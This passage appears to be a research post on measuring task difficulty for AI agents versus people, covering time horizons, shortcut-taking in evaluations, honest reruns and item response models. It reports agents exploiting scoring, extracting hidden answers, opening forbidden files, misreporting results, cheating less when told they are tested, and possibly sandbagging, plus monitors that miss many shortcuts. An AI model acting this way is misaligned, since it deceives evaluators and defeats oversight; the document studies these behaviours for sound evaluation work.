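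Nguyen and Fithian cite this result as an example of a weak link between human time and success, but METR measured the length of the videos and had no human completion times. The two can differ because a person can skip to the relevant part of a video. The result therefore counts against using video length as a substitute for human time, but it doesn't show whether human time itself would have predicted success. METR found the same problem with another substitute, the price paid for freelance coding jobs, which was unrelated to how often OpenAI's o1 completed them.

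A much larger body of evidence comes from ordinary office and service work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on written examples of 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work reported how long each example would take and rated the responses from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more, meaning a manager would accept the response without edits, counted as a success. The models succeeded 60% of the time, and a tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27.

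Mertens and colleagues' slope is about 0.08 logits per doubling of human time, against 0.6 for METR's tasks. With METR's slope, going from a 30-minute task to an 8-hour one lowers the success rate of the agent in the earlier example from 77% to 23%. With Mertens and colleagues' slope, the same change would lower a model's success rate from 60% to 52%. METR treats a time horizon as meaningless for a benchmark if most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling. None of the 22 job families reaches that level, and in half of them the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The steepest slope, for personal care and service, is about 0.12 per doubling. The slope for computer and mathematical jobs is 0.09, so human time is not a good predictor even for computer work.

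Random errors in the reported times would flatten the slope, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap with METR's data. That error seems too large, given that METR puts 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Mertens and colleagues think the gap is more likely to exist because METR's tasks are fairly deterministic, while their own are open-ended.

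The survey's design may matter too. Each model wrote a single response of at most 700 words, without tools or files, from a prompt that contained all the information it needed. If a person would spend most of a 20-hour task collecting that information, the model had only the shorter part left to do. The models were answering questions rather than working as full agents, so the flat slope may not hold for agents that have to collect the information themselves.

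Even where time predicts difficulty, the horizon depends on the kind of work, so a researcher can't apply a horizon measured on code to spreadsheets. METR estimated that in March 2025 the best agents' horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were about 50 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. An agent with a 100-minute horizon in software and a 2-minute horizon in computer use would have an 88% chance of completing a 10-minute software task, but a 20% chance of completing a 10-minute task that involves clicking through menus. These figures are rough because METR had only overall scores for the main computer-use benchmark and had to assume how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. Newer agents may also have narrowed the gap.

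The slope can also change as agents improve, so a conversion that worked for one agent needs to be checked again for newer ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, human time predicted fairly well which questions GPT-4 Turbo would fail, but it hardly predicted the failures of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once an agent solves nearly every question, its few remaining failures may come from mistakes in the answer key or other oddities unrelated to how long the questions take people.

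### Messy tasks

Some tasks in METR's own collection are harder for agents than expected from their length. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the environment changes on its own, and whether the task uses up a limited resource. Each extra factor lowered success to about 8 percentage points below the time formula's prediction. For a task with a success rate near 50%, that is about a third of a logit, or roughly the effect of making the task 1.5 times longer. Five extra factors would be like making it six or seven times longer.

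The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15, so the formula probably makes ordinary professional work look too easy for agents. They caution that they picked the factors partly because agents of the time seemed to struggle with them, which may exaggerate the effect and make it less useful for later agents.

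The transcripts showed a similar pattern. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function with as few queries as possible. Agents did badly when they had no easy way to check their work. Half of the 32 failed o1 runs the researchers examined ended with the agent giving up or submitting an unchecked answer.

The pattern is harder to find for newer agents. GPT-5.4 rated METR's longer tasks on about 25 yes-or-no properties, including whether the agent could easily check its own score and whether known methods were enough. Almost none of these properties predicted which tasks would be harder than their length implied for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the properties may still matter, since the margins of error were wide, but nobody has a reliable checklist for converting human time into difficulty for an agent.

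### One task and the average of many

Kwa and colleagues' repository issues show how far a single task can stray from the average. Three of the issues were about equally long, whether one goes by the maintainer's times or the contractors'. Maintainers graded the agents' fixes from 0 (wrong) to 1 (ready to merge), and the average grades were:

| Issue | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
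| Create a missing output folder | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Second half of a two-part issue | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Write comments in ten files | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a perfect fix for one issue every time and never produced an acceptable one for another, though any formula based on time would have given it nearly the same chance on both. The agent that did worse also differs between the first two rows, so even a perfect difficulty rating for each issue would not have predicted every cell.

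Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's whole collection. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. If the straight-line formula gave each agent's true chance of passing each task, that share should have been about 60%.

Suppose ten tasks have a human time equal to an agent's horizon, and the agent always solves five of them and never solves the other five. The formula's 50% is correct as an average but wrong for every task. If a researcher compares the agent on one of these tasks with a person who has a real 50% chance of success, the agent's own chance will be either 100% or 0%. The agent doesn't need a shortcut on a task it always solves, and it can't succeed without one on a task it never solves, so the researcher will learn little from its shortcut rate about how it behaves at 50%.

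Averaging also makes the curve flatter than it is for any one kind of task. Suppose that tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 2 logits. To produce an average slope of 0.86, the slope for tasks of typical difficulty has to be about 1.33. For the agent with a 2-hour horizon, 30-minute tasks then look like this:

- a task one standard deviation easier than typical: 98%
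- a typical task: 86%
- a task one standard deviation harder than typical: 46%
- the average over all 30-minute tasks: 77%

The formula's 77% is too low for most of these tasks and much too high for the hard ones, where shortcuts are most tempting.

### When to rely on time and when to run the agent

These errors partly cancel over many tasks. With the same 2-logit spread, the average difficulty of 25 unrelated tasks has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4 logits. If the 25 tasks come from five families, the benefit is smaller, because errors within a family tend to go in the same direction. Human time can therefore stand in for difficulty when comparing large, varied groups of tasks or listing candidates to test properly. The tasks should resemble ones on which the agent's horizon and slope are already known, and the slope should be well above METR's cut-off of 0.25 per doubling. People should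 have been timed on the tasks, and the groups should differ in human time by more than the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

Deciding whether a particular agent should do a particular task requires running the agent on that task. This matters most for messy work, work outside software, and tasks longer than those in existing collections. Running an agent usually costs much less than human work, so a researcher who has already paid several professionals to do a task and record their times would save little by skipping the agent runs.

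Sometimes these runs are impossible, because the developer has withdrawn the model or because nobody can separate the shortcut from the task. In the first case, results from other agents can help, because agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. The average correlation between two models' results in Kwa and colleagues' data was 0.73, though part of that reflects the length of the tasks. In the second case, other agents may have taken the same shortcut, so a difficulty estimated from their passes, as in BRIDGE, could make the task look too easy. Human time from honest baselines avoids this problem and is then the best evidence available, but the researcher should use the whole range of likely difficulties in the comparison. For the 30-minute task above, that range gives a chance of success from about 46% to 98%.

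## Measuring success rates in separate honest attempts

The direct way to find an agent's chance of success on a task is to run the agent several times and count its successes. But if the task has a flaw that the agent can exploit, some runs will end in a shortcut, and those runs don't show whether honest work would have succeeded. A researcher can use this set of runs to measure how often the agent takes shortcuts, but needs a second set, with the shortcut closed or with checks to catch it, to measure how hard the task is for the agent.

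### What a shortcut hides

Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times, and honest work would succeed in 30 attempts and fail in 70. In half of those 70, the agent takes a working shortcut instead of failing. The researcher sees 30 honest successes, 35 shortcuts and 35 failures, and can estimate the honest success probability in three ways:

- counting shortcuts as failures: 30 ÷ 100 = 30%
- discarding them: 30 ÷ 65 = 46%
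- counting them as successes: 65 ÷ 100 = 65%

The first answer is correct, because every shortcut replaced a failure. Now suppose the agent takes a shortcut in 35% of attempts, regardless of whether honest work would have succeeded, perhaps because it always looks for an answer file first. Honest work would still succeed 30% of the time, so out of 100 attempts, the 65 without shortcuts produce 19.5 successes on average. Counting shortcuts as failures now gives a success rate of 19.5%, which is too low, and counting them as successes gives 54.5%, which is too high. Discarding them gives the correct rate, 19.5 ÷ 65 = 30%.

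The researcher can't tell from the counts alone which case applies. An agent with a 46% chance of succeeding honestly that took shortcuts at random would also produce about 30 successes, 35 shortcuts and 35 failures. If the agent took shortcuts only when honest work would have succeeded, its chance of succeeding honestly would be 65%. The researcher can conclude only that this chance lies between 30% and 65%, a range of about 1.5 logits.

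That range is 35 percentage points wide because 35% of attempts ended in a shortcut. This share varies widely between agents. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. At those rates, the method of counting shortcut attempts would barely affect the first agent's estimate but could largely determine the second's.

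Counting shortcuts as failures is especially harmful in a study of shortcuts. Two agents might each have a 30% chance of completing a task honestly, but one never takes shortcuts and the other takes them in a random 35% of attempts. If the researcher counts shortcuts as failures, the task looks about 0.6 logits harder for the second agent. An analyst might then attribute some of that agent's shortcuts to the apparent extra difficulty, when the shortcuts created it.

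### Both patterns in one study

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case similar to the example. The researchers gave 22 models one run at each of 23 security puzzles, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string. The agents could search the web, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. Of the 506 runs, 132 succeeded without a shortcut, 78 succeeded with the help of one, and 89 attempted one but failed.

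Counting every run with a shortcut as a failure gives a success rate of 26%. Discarding those runs gives 39%, and counting the 78 passes as successes gives 42%. The clean success rate was 36% when the researchers told the agents to solve the puzzles legitimately, and 34% with a sterner warning that cheating meant automatic failure. So some of the runs that ended in shortcuts would probably have succeeded honestly, but fewer than discarding them implies.

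The average combines two agents that behaved very differently. Without an instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted shortcuts on 15 of the 23 puzzles and solved the other eight cleanly, a success rate of 35% if shortcuts count as failures. When told to work legitimately, it solved 20 cleanly, or 87%. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted shortcuts on 12 puzzles and solved two cleanly without an instruction, and it again solved only two cleanly under either instruction. Opus seems to have taken shortcuts mostly on puzzles it could solve, and Haiku mostly on puzzles it couldn't.

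The timing of the shortcuts also suggests mixed motives. Half began before agents were 42% of the way through a session, which is earlier than expected if agents take shortcuts only after running out of honest ideas. But some shortcuts clearly follow failure. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes a Claude Opus agent that failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's designs. The agent wrote that it shouldn't look at them, then opened the file in its next action.

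### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the treatment of shortcuts mattered most. METR caught the agent taking shortcuts more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

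METR calculated the agent's 50% time horizon in all three ways. The 95% intervals are ranges calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of studies:

| Treatment of shortcuts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

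If the slope is 0.86, as in the earlier examples, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people 11.3 hours would be 50% under the first treatment, 83% under the second and at least 94% under the third. These figures are only illustrative, because the true slope may differ from 0.86 and probably depends on the treatment.

The interval for the discarding method is so wide because discarding attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong agent. The same could happen with other agents and kinds of work. According to Infobae, Claude Fable 5.1 took shortcuts in 5% of certain game tasks but in 100% of knowledge-work scenarios on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. Discarding the attempts that used shortcuts would leave no knowledge-work results to analyse.

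METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judges from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the agent is not far beyond the state of the art, which counts against the highest figure. Its usual method avoids giving an agent credit for work it didn't do. That is sensible for measuring capability, but in a study of shortcuts it could make the tasks look too hard for the agent and so excuse its behaviour. Only new runs without the shortcuts would show how hard the tasks are for the agent.

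### Setting up the honest runs

The most reliable way to get honest runs is to close the flaw, for example by moving an answer file out of the agent's reach. If that isn't possible, the researcher has to check every run for shortcuts, and checks can miss many of them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how many, using coding tasks altered so that the tests contradicted the written instructions and an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. Monitors built on two Claude models caught 86–89% of the shortcuts on short programming problems, but only 42–65% on larger ones that involved many files.

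A monitor that catches 60% of shortcuts would miss 14 of the 35 in the first example. Even with the detected shortcuts counted as failures, the estimate would be 44% instead of 30%. Newer monitors may do better. A researcher can estimate a monitor's detection rate by including a few impossible tasks among the real ones and measuring the share of passes on those tasks that the monitor flags.

Kouremetis and colleagues had a language model read each transcript, but it tended to overlook shortcuts in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for the answer file at step 200. They therefore added a program that flagged suspicious commands and web searches. The language model then re-examined cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the rest. METR also combines automatic flags with human review.

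An agent's own account of its work cannot replace these checks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which the grader at first seemed to be wrongly flagging honest runs. Closer inspection showed that the agent had misreported the numbers its code used.

Honest runs should use the same model, tools, budget, instructions and scoring as the runs that measure shortcuts, and differ only in that the flaw is closed. Even a change of testing software can affect the result. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new testing software, the o3 agent's time horizon was 94 minutes on the old system and 78 minutes on the new one. GPT-4o also scored significantly higher on the old system. A researcher who measured shortcuts on one system and honest success on the other could mistake such a difference for an effect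 of closing the flaw.

Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the shortcut rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Agents should therefore get the same number of submissions whether the flaw is open or closed.

Each run should start from a clean copy of the task, with no files or notes from earlier runs. Otherwise the agent can reuse an earlier solution, and its success is weak evidence of how likely it is to solve the task from scratch.

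### How many runs are enough

METR runs each agent six times per task. That works well for a time horizon, which combines results from many tasks, but it leaves great uncertainty about any one task. If an agent fails all of eight runs, its chance of success could still be fairly high. With a true chance of p, eight failures in a row happen with probability (1 − p)⁸. Setting this equal to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for each end of a 95% interval, gives

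$$p = 1-0.025^{1/8} \approx 37\%$$

So 0 successes in 8 runs is compatible with a chance of up to 37%. The same method gives a range of 16% to 84% for 4 successes in 8:

| Runs | Range if none succeed | Range if half succeed | Half succeed: relative difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0–37% | 16–84% | −1.7 to +1.7 |
| 20 | 0–17% | 27–73% | −1.0 to +1.0 |
| 50 | 0–7% | 36–64% | −0.6 to +0.6 |
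| 100 | 0–4% | 40–60% | −0.4 to +0.4 |

Halving the width of the uncertainty range takes roughly four times as many runs. Estimating one agent's chance of success on one task to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs if the chance is near 50%. Fewer runs are enough if a statistical model pools results across tasks.

Agents tend to pass a given task every time or fail it every time, so many tasks won't have a success rate near 50%. But an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task has a 53% chance of passing it six times in a row, so an agent that has always passed a task may still occasionally fail it.

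A plan that needs fewer runs is to run every candidate task eight times, then use the remaining runs on tasks with two to six successes. The final estimate should use only the later runs, since some tasks will have passed the first screening by luck.

Kouremetis and colleagues ran each agent only once per puzzle under each instruction, so they couldn't calculate such ranges directly. Instead, they compared results on puzzles where an agent took no shortcut under either of two instructions, and found that the result still changed 18.9% of the time. They concluded that an agent's total could differ by about four puzzles out of 23 by chance. Claude Opus 4.8's increase from 8 to 20 clean solutions is much larger than that.

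### When closing the flaw changes the task

Closing a loophole in a task can also remove something honest workers need. In the *ImpossibleBench* study, hiding the tests from agents cut successful shortcuts to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Honest programmers use tests to find errors in their code, so hiding the tests probably made the tasks harder. Part of the drop may also reflect lost shortcuts, because agents sometimes cheat on solvable tasks.

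Letting agents read the tests but not change them worked better. Zhong and colleagues found that this restored honest performance and stopped agents from rewriting the tests, but it didn't stop them from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Researchers who use this version still have to check the runs.

Web access poses a similar problem. In the security study, 96% of the runs with shortcuts involved web searches, so disconnecting the agents from the web would have prevented nearly all of them. But the agents also used the web to read documentation and learn general techniques, which the researchers counted as honest work. Blocking only pages with solutions to the puzzles would do less harm than blocking the whole web, but finding every such page is hard.

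The easiest way to discourage shortcuts is to instruct the agent not to take them. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, a researcher behind CheatBench, says that a line such as "Do your own work" is sometimes effective. The wording can matter a lot. On one set of impossible tasks, the strictest of Zhong and colleagues' four prompts cut GPT-5's shortcut rate from 92% to 1% without significantly affecting its performance on the original tasks. With the same prompt, o3's rate was still 33%, so an instruction that works for one agent may fail for another.

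An instruction also changes the rules. The security study's original prompt didn't prohibit searching for a published solution, and a person might reasonably have thought it was allowed. If the purpose is to learn how workers behave when the rules are vague, the runs that measure shortcuts should keep the vague wording. The honest runs can use a stricter prompt, as long as it doesn't make the work itself harder or easier.

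A researcher can test for such a change by giving both versions of the task to workers who rarely take shortcuts. If these workers do equally well with the flaw open and closed, closing it probably hasn't affected the honest work. If they do worse when it is closed, the researcher should look for a less disruptive fix.

### Whether the agent is trying

An agent might also fail honest runs on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The task would then look harder for the agent than it is, so the researcher would compare the agent with people who were really struggling. If people take more shortcuts when they struggle, the agent would look better than it should.

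Agents may behave differently in tests. In a task where Fable 5.2 often took a shortcut, peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns shortcuts, not effort, but an agent that cheats less when told it is in a test might also adjust how hard it works.

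Reading an agent's reasoning won't settle whether it has noticed the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. OpenAI warns in its documentation that this could mean the model notices tests less often, or that it notices them without mentioning it.

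A better check uses the runs in which the flaw was open. Suppose 30 of 100 such runs ended in honest success and 35 used a shortcut. Apart from sampling error, the agent's chance of succeeding honestly should then be between 30% and 65%, where the upper figure assumes that all 35 shortcut runs would otherwise have succeeded honestly. If the separate honest runs give a success rate of 10%, either closing the flaw made the task harder or the agent didn't try as hard.

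Small samples make this check difficult to use. In the security study, Alibaba's Qwen 3-7 Max produced nine clean solutions with no instruction and five under the stern warning. The drop could mean less effort, but it is within the researchers' margin for chance. The problem was easier to spot with xAI's Grok 4.20. Under the milder instruction, it ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages, and in 13 runs it never used a tool. The researchers excluded these runs because they contained no valid attempts. Whatever the cause, counting them as failures would have made the puzzles look almost impossible for that agent.

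The check also misses an agent that deliberately underperforms whether or not the flaw is open. To detect this, a researcher can look for runs that stop with most of the budget unused or fail at steps the agent handles easily elsewhere. The researcher can also repeat some runs with a different stated purpose. If success rises when the prompt presents the task as ordinary work, the lower rate isn't a good measure of what the agent can do.

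### People can't start fresh

Unlike an agent, a person can't repeat a task from a clean start, because the second attempt will also reflect what they learned from the first.

One solution is to estimate a person's chance of honest success from the results of similar people. The researcher recruits a group with comparable skills and randomly assigns half to the version with the flaw and half to the version without it. The second group's success rate is an estimate of how often the first group would have succeeded honestly. Random assignment keeps stronger people from ending up mostly on one version. Differences between people can matter a great deal. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift agents' time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

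A group's success rate can still be a poor estimate for its individual members, so it helps to sort people into narrower groups with a short skills test beforehand. The test should use different tasks, so that it doesn't give people practice on the one being measured.

The second solution is to give each person *parallel tasks*, which require the same work on different material. One person might extract identifiers from two different service logs, with the shortcut open in one and closed in the other. Half the people should start with one log and half with the other, in case one is harder. Someone who finds a shortcut in the first log will look for it in the second, so it seems safer to give the closed version first. But practice then makes the open version easier. A further group can do two closed versions in a row to measure the effect of practice.

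Both designs need many more people than researchers usually time on a task. In 2025, METR collected about five baseline attempts per task for its longer tasks. If three of five people succeed, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Twenty people would narrow the range as much as 20 agent runs would, but on a four-hour task that means 80 hours of paid professional work. In most studies, human success rates will therefore be more uncertain than agent success rates.

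### Checking that people worked honestly

People's attempts also need checks, and the most obvious concern now is undisclosed AI use. The strongest agents solve nearly all of METR's tasks that take people less than half an hour, so a person who would probably fail a short task could probably pass it by secretly using an agent.

Suppose 40 people attempt a task, and each has a 50% chance of solving it alone. Ten of them secretly use an AI tool that raises their chance to 90%. The group will average 24 successes instead of 20, so the researcher will record a 60% success rate. The task will then look about 0.4 logits easier for people than it is.

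METR's screen recordings can show a chatbot open on the same computer, but not one on a phone. A supervised room with computers the researcher provides is safer, but it is costly and may feel unlike ordinary work. The researcher can also ask people to explain their solutions afterwards. Someone who can't say why a line of code is there may not have written it, though people also copy code from legitimate sources without fully understanding it.

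Another approach is to estimate how common secret AI use was without identifying anyone. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails say truthfully whether they used an AI tool. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people who got heads and the other 10 from the half who got tails, so about 20% of people used a tool. Nobody's answer reveals that they used a tool, which removes one reason to lie. The estimate is less precise than one from asking directly. With 400 people it is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, but with 40 people only to within about 30.

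If the people in the study normally use AI at work, banning it may be wrong, because the task would be harder than the one they face in their jobs. Using a permitted tool isn't a shortcut. The researcher should allow AI in both versions of the task and record that the result describes people working with AI.

The three treatments from the first example also apply to people who break an appropriate ban. Suppose the checks find that 10 of 40 people used a forbidden tool, and 15 of the other 30 succeeded. Discarding the 10 gives a success rate of 50%. But the honest rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 38%, if all 10 would have failed without the tool, to 63%, if all 10 would have succeeded.

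## Fitting one item response model to people and agents

Honest attempts show how hard a task is for the workers who made them. Few studies have every person and every agent attempt every task, so many worker-task pairs have no result. An item response model can fill these gaps. It estimates a worker's ability from their results on the tasks they attempted, then predicts their chance of success on tasks that only others attempted.

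### Fitting a small table

With two tasks, one can fit the Rasch model on paper. Suppose 40 people and 20 agents each attempt tasks A and B once:

| | Solved both | Solved only A | Solved only B | Solved neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Agents | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

In the Rasch model, a worker's odds of solving a task are e^(θ−b). Dividing the chance of solving only A by the chance of solving only B gives

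$$\frac{P(\text{only A})}{P(\text{only B})}=\frac{e^{\theta-b_A}}{e^{\theta-b_B}}=e^{\,b_B-b_A}$$

The worker's ability cancels out of the ratio of workers who solved only A to workers who solved only B, so the ratio should be the same for weak and strong workers. Among the people, 15 solved only A and 5 solved only B, so B is harder by ln(15/5) = 1.1 logits. The agents' counts, 6 and 2, give the same gap, although agents solved both tasks less often than people did (55% against 73% for A, and 35% against 48% for B). Workers who solved both tasks or neither don't affect the estimates, which are imprecise because they use only 20 people and 8 agents. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.1 to 2.1 logits for people and −0.5 to 2.7 for agents.

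Once the difficulties are known, the estimate of a worker's ability is the value of θ at which the expected number of tasks solved equals the actual number. For example, a worker who solves two of three tasks with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 has an estimated ability of 0.8, because the chances of success at that θ are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.0. In the Rasch model, the estimate is the same whichever two tasks the worker solved. A worker who solves all three has no finite estimate, because the expected total gets closer to 3 as θ grows but never reaches it.

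Software repeats these steps on larger tables. It starts from rough difficulties, estimates the abilities, uses them to improve the difficulties, and stops when the estimates settle. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses this method to estimate the abilities of more than 6,500 language models.

They used the two-parameter model, in which the logit of success is a(θ − b). The discrimination a complicates the idea of a harder task. Let task X have a = 0.5 and b = 0, and task Y have a = 2 and b = 0.5:

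| Worker's ability | Chance on X | Chance on Y |
|---|---|---|
| θ = −1 | 38% | 5% |
| θ = 2 | 73% | 95% |

Y is harder than X for the weaker worker and easier for the stronger one. A researcher using this model has to match workers on a(b − θ), because b − θ alone no longer determines the chance of success.

Discrimination also seems to carry over poorly from one setting to another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 102 language models on 250 maths problems in 11 languages and fitted each language separately. With the two-parameter model, agreement between languages on the ranking of the problems, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. If translation alone changes discrimination this much among the same language models, switching from people to agents may well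 change it more. That is a good reason to start with the one-parameter model and add discrimination only if it improves predictions on held-out results for both groups.

Dhar and colleagues also fitted a three-parameter model, which gives each task a minimum chance of success to allow for lucky guesses. Guessing rarely matters when the task is to repair a program, but an available shortcut can produce the same pattern, since even a worker with very low ability may pass by copying the answer. This is another reason to fit the model only to honest attempts.

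### Why separate fits don't line up

The zero of an ability scale is a convention. In the two-parameter model the unit is also a convention, because doubling every ability θ and difficulty b while halving every discrimination a changes no prediction. Takayama and Shimizu set the average ability of a reference group of models to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, separately for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. An ability of 1 in law is therefore not comparable to an ability of 1 in chemistry.

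If a researcher fits the model to people and agents separately and sets the mean ability in each group to 0, the average person and the average agent get the same ability estimate, even if one of them solves far more tasks.

This causes no problem as long as each prediction stays within one fit, because the researcher can compare the predicted chances of success directly. It becomes a problem when the researcher wants to predict how an agent will do on a task that only people have attempted, or the reverse. The task's difficulty then comes from one fit and the worker's ability from the other, and the difference between them is meaningless until the researcher links the two scales.

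### Linking the scales

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that researchers usually link two scales through test questions or test-takers that appear in both data sets. It uses language models as the common test-takers because a model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue. No worker is both a person and an agent, so a study of the two has to link their scales through anchor tasks, which both groups attempt.

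Good anchor tasks cover the range of difficulties and the types of work in the study. Both groups should sometimes pass and sometimes fail them. If every agent passes a task, its estimated difficulty for agents tends towards minus infinity (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026), and the task can't help place the two groups on a common scale. Any flaw that permits a shortcut should be fixed for both groups, and neither group should have seen a published solution.

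People and agents also have to be scored the same way. Takayama and Shimizu studied 22 models that appeared on two public leaderboards, both of which used the MMLU questions. One leaderboard recorded whether a model's answer was right, and the other recorded the probability it gave to the right answer. The same models tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong records. Most of the difference in average scores disappeared when the researchers counted a model's most probable option as its answer. If people and agents are scored by different rules, part of the effect of those rules will appear as a difference in ability when their scales are linked.

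With suitable anchors, the researcher can link the scales in three ways:

- *Fit everyone jointly.* People and agents go into one table, with blanks where a worker skipped a task, and each anchor gets a single difficulty.
- *Fit each group separately.* Each anchor gets two difficulties, and the average gap between them shows how far to shift one scale.
- *Fix the difficulties at the human values.* The researcher then estimates only the agents' abilities. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a version of this method to place language models that rate hate speech on a scale built from human ratings.

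A joint fit uses the data efficiently but assumes that each anchor task is equally hard for people and agents of the same ability, which may be false. It can also give more weight to the group with more attempts. If 20 agents attempt a task eight times each and 100 people attempt it once, the agents supply 160 of the 260 results. It seems best to fit the groups separately first, to see where their difficulty estimates differ, and then fit them jointly once the anchors have passed a check.

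### One bad anchor out of five

Here are the results of two separate fits with five anchors, ignoring sampling error:

| Anchor | Difficulty in people's fit | Difficulty in agents' fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

For four of the five anchors, subtracting 0.5 logits from the difficulty on the agents' scale gives the difficulty on the people's scale. Anchor 4 is 2 logits harder for agents than the other anchors would suggest, perhaps because it depends on reading a chart. Including it raises the average difference from 0.5 to 0.9 logits, which shifts the alignment by 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 logits.

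An agent with an ability of 1.9 on the agents' scale belongs at 1.4 on the people's scale, but the average puts it at 1.0. The researcher gives it a task with a difficulty of 1.0 that only people have attempted, and expects a 50% chance of success. The agent's ability is actually 0.4 above the task's difficulty, so the chance is 60%.

The error goes the other way for people. A task that only agents have attempted, with a difficulty of 1.9 on their scale, also seems to belong at 1.0 but is really at 1.4. A person with an ability of 1.0 has a 40% chance of solving it, not the 50% the researcher expects. If the study compares this person with the agent, the two seem equally likely to succeed, but their chances differ by 20 percentage points.

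Using the median difference instead of the average would give the correct shift of 0.5. More anchors would also help, since one such task among 20 would move the average by only 0.1 logits. Neither remedy works if many of the anchors are bad.

In the two-parameter model, the scales may also need stretching. The usual correction multiplies the agents' difficulties by the ratio of the anchors' standard deviation for people to their standard deviation for agents, then shifts them. If three anchors have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 for people but −1, 0 and 1 for agents, a shift alone would leave the hardest one a full logit too low. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports such compression when language models simulate students. Agents that try their best may not show it, since those models were imitating people, but the spread of the anchor difficulties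 is easy to check.

### Testing for differential item functioning

Anchor 4 shows differential item functioning (DIF). Real estimates are noisy, so a researcher has to judge whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce.

The two-task calculation offers a simple test for DIF. Among people who solved exactly one of anchors 3 and 4, say 20 solved only anchor 3 and 10 solved only anchor 4. Anchor 4 is then ln 2 = 0.7 logits harder for people. Among agents the counts are 15 and 1, so it is ln 15 = 2.7 logits harder for them. The difference is the 2 logits of DIF, but its standard error is the square root of 1/20 + 1/10 + 1/15 + 1/1, which is 1.1. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.2 and includes zero, so the test could easily miss DIF large enough to spoil the alignment.

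A stronger test uses all the other tasks to estimate ability, then compares people and agents whose estimates are similar. Dhar and colleagues used the anchors for this. For each language other than English, they:

1. took as anchors the quarter of problems whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages;
2. used those anchors to align the language's scale with the English one;
3. calculated how far each remaining problem's difficulty had shifted;
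4. compared each shift with its standard error, using a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

They traced the disagreement between languages to particular problems rather than to a language as a whole. Some maths problems kept nearly the same rank in all 11 languages, with a standard deviation of about 3 places, while others had one as high as 92. Disagreement between agents and people may also be concentrated in particular problems. That would make linking easier, because a researcher can remove a few bad anchors but can't do much if all of them are slightly wrong.

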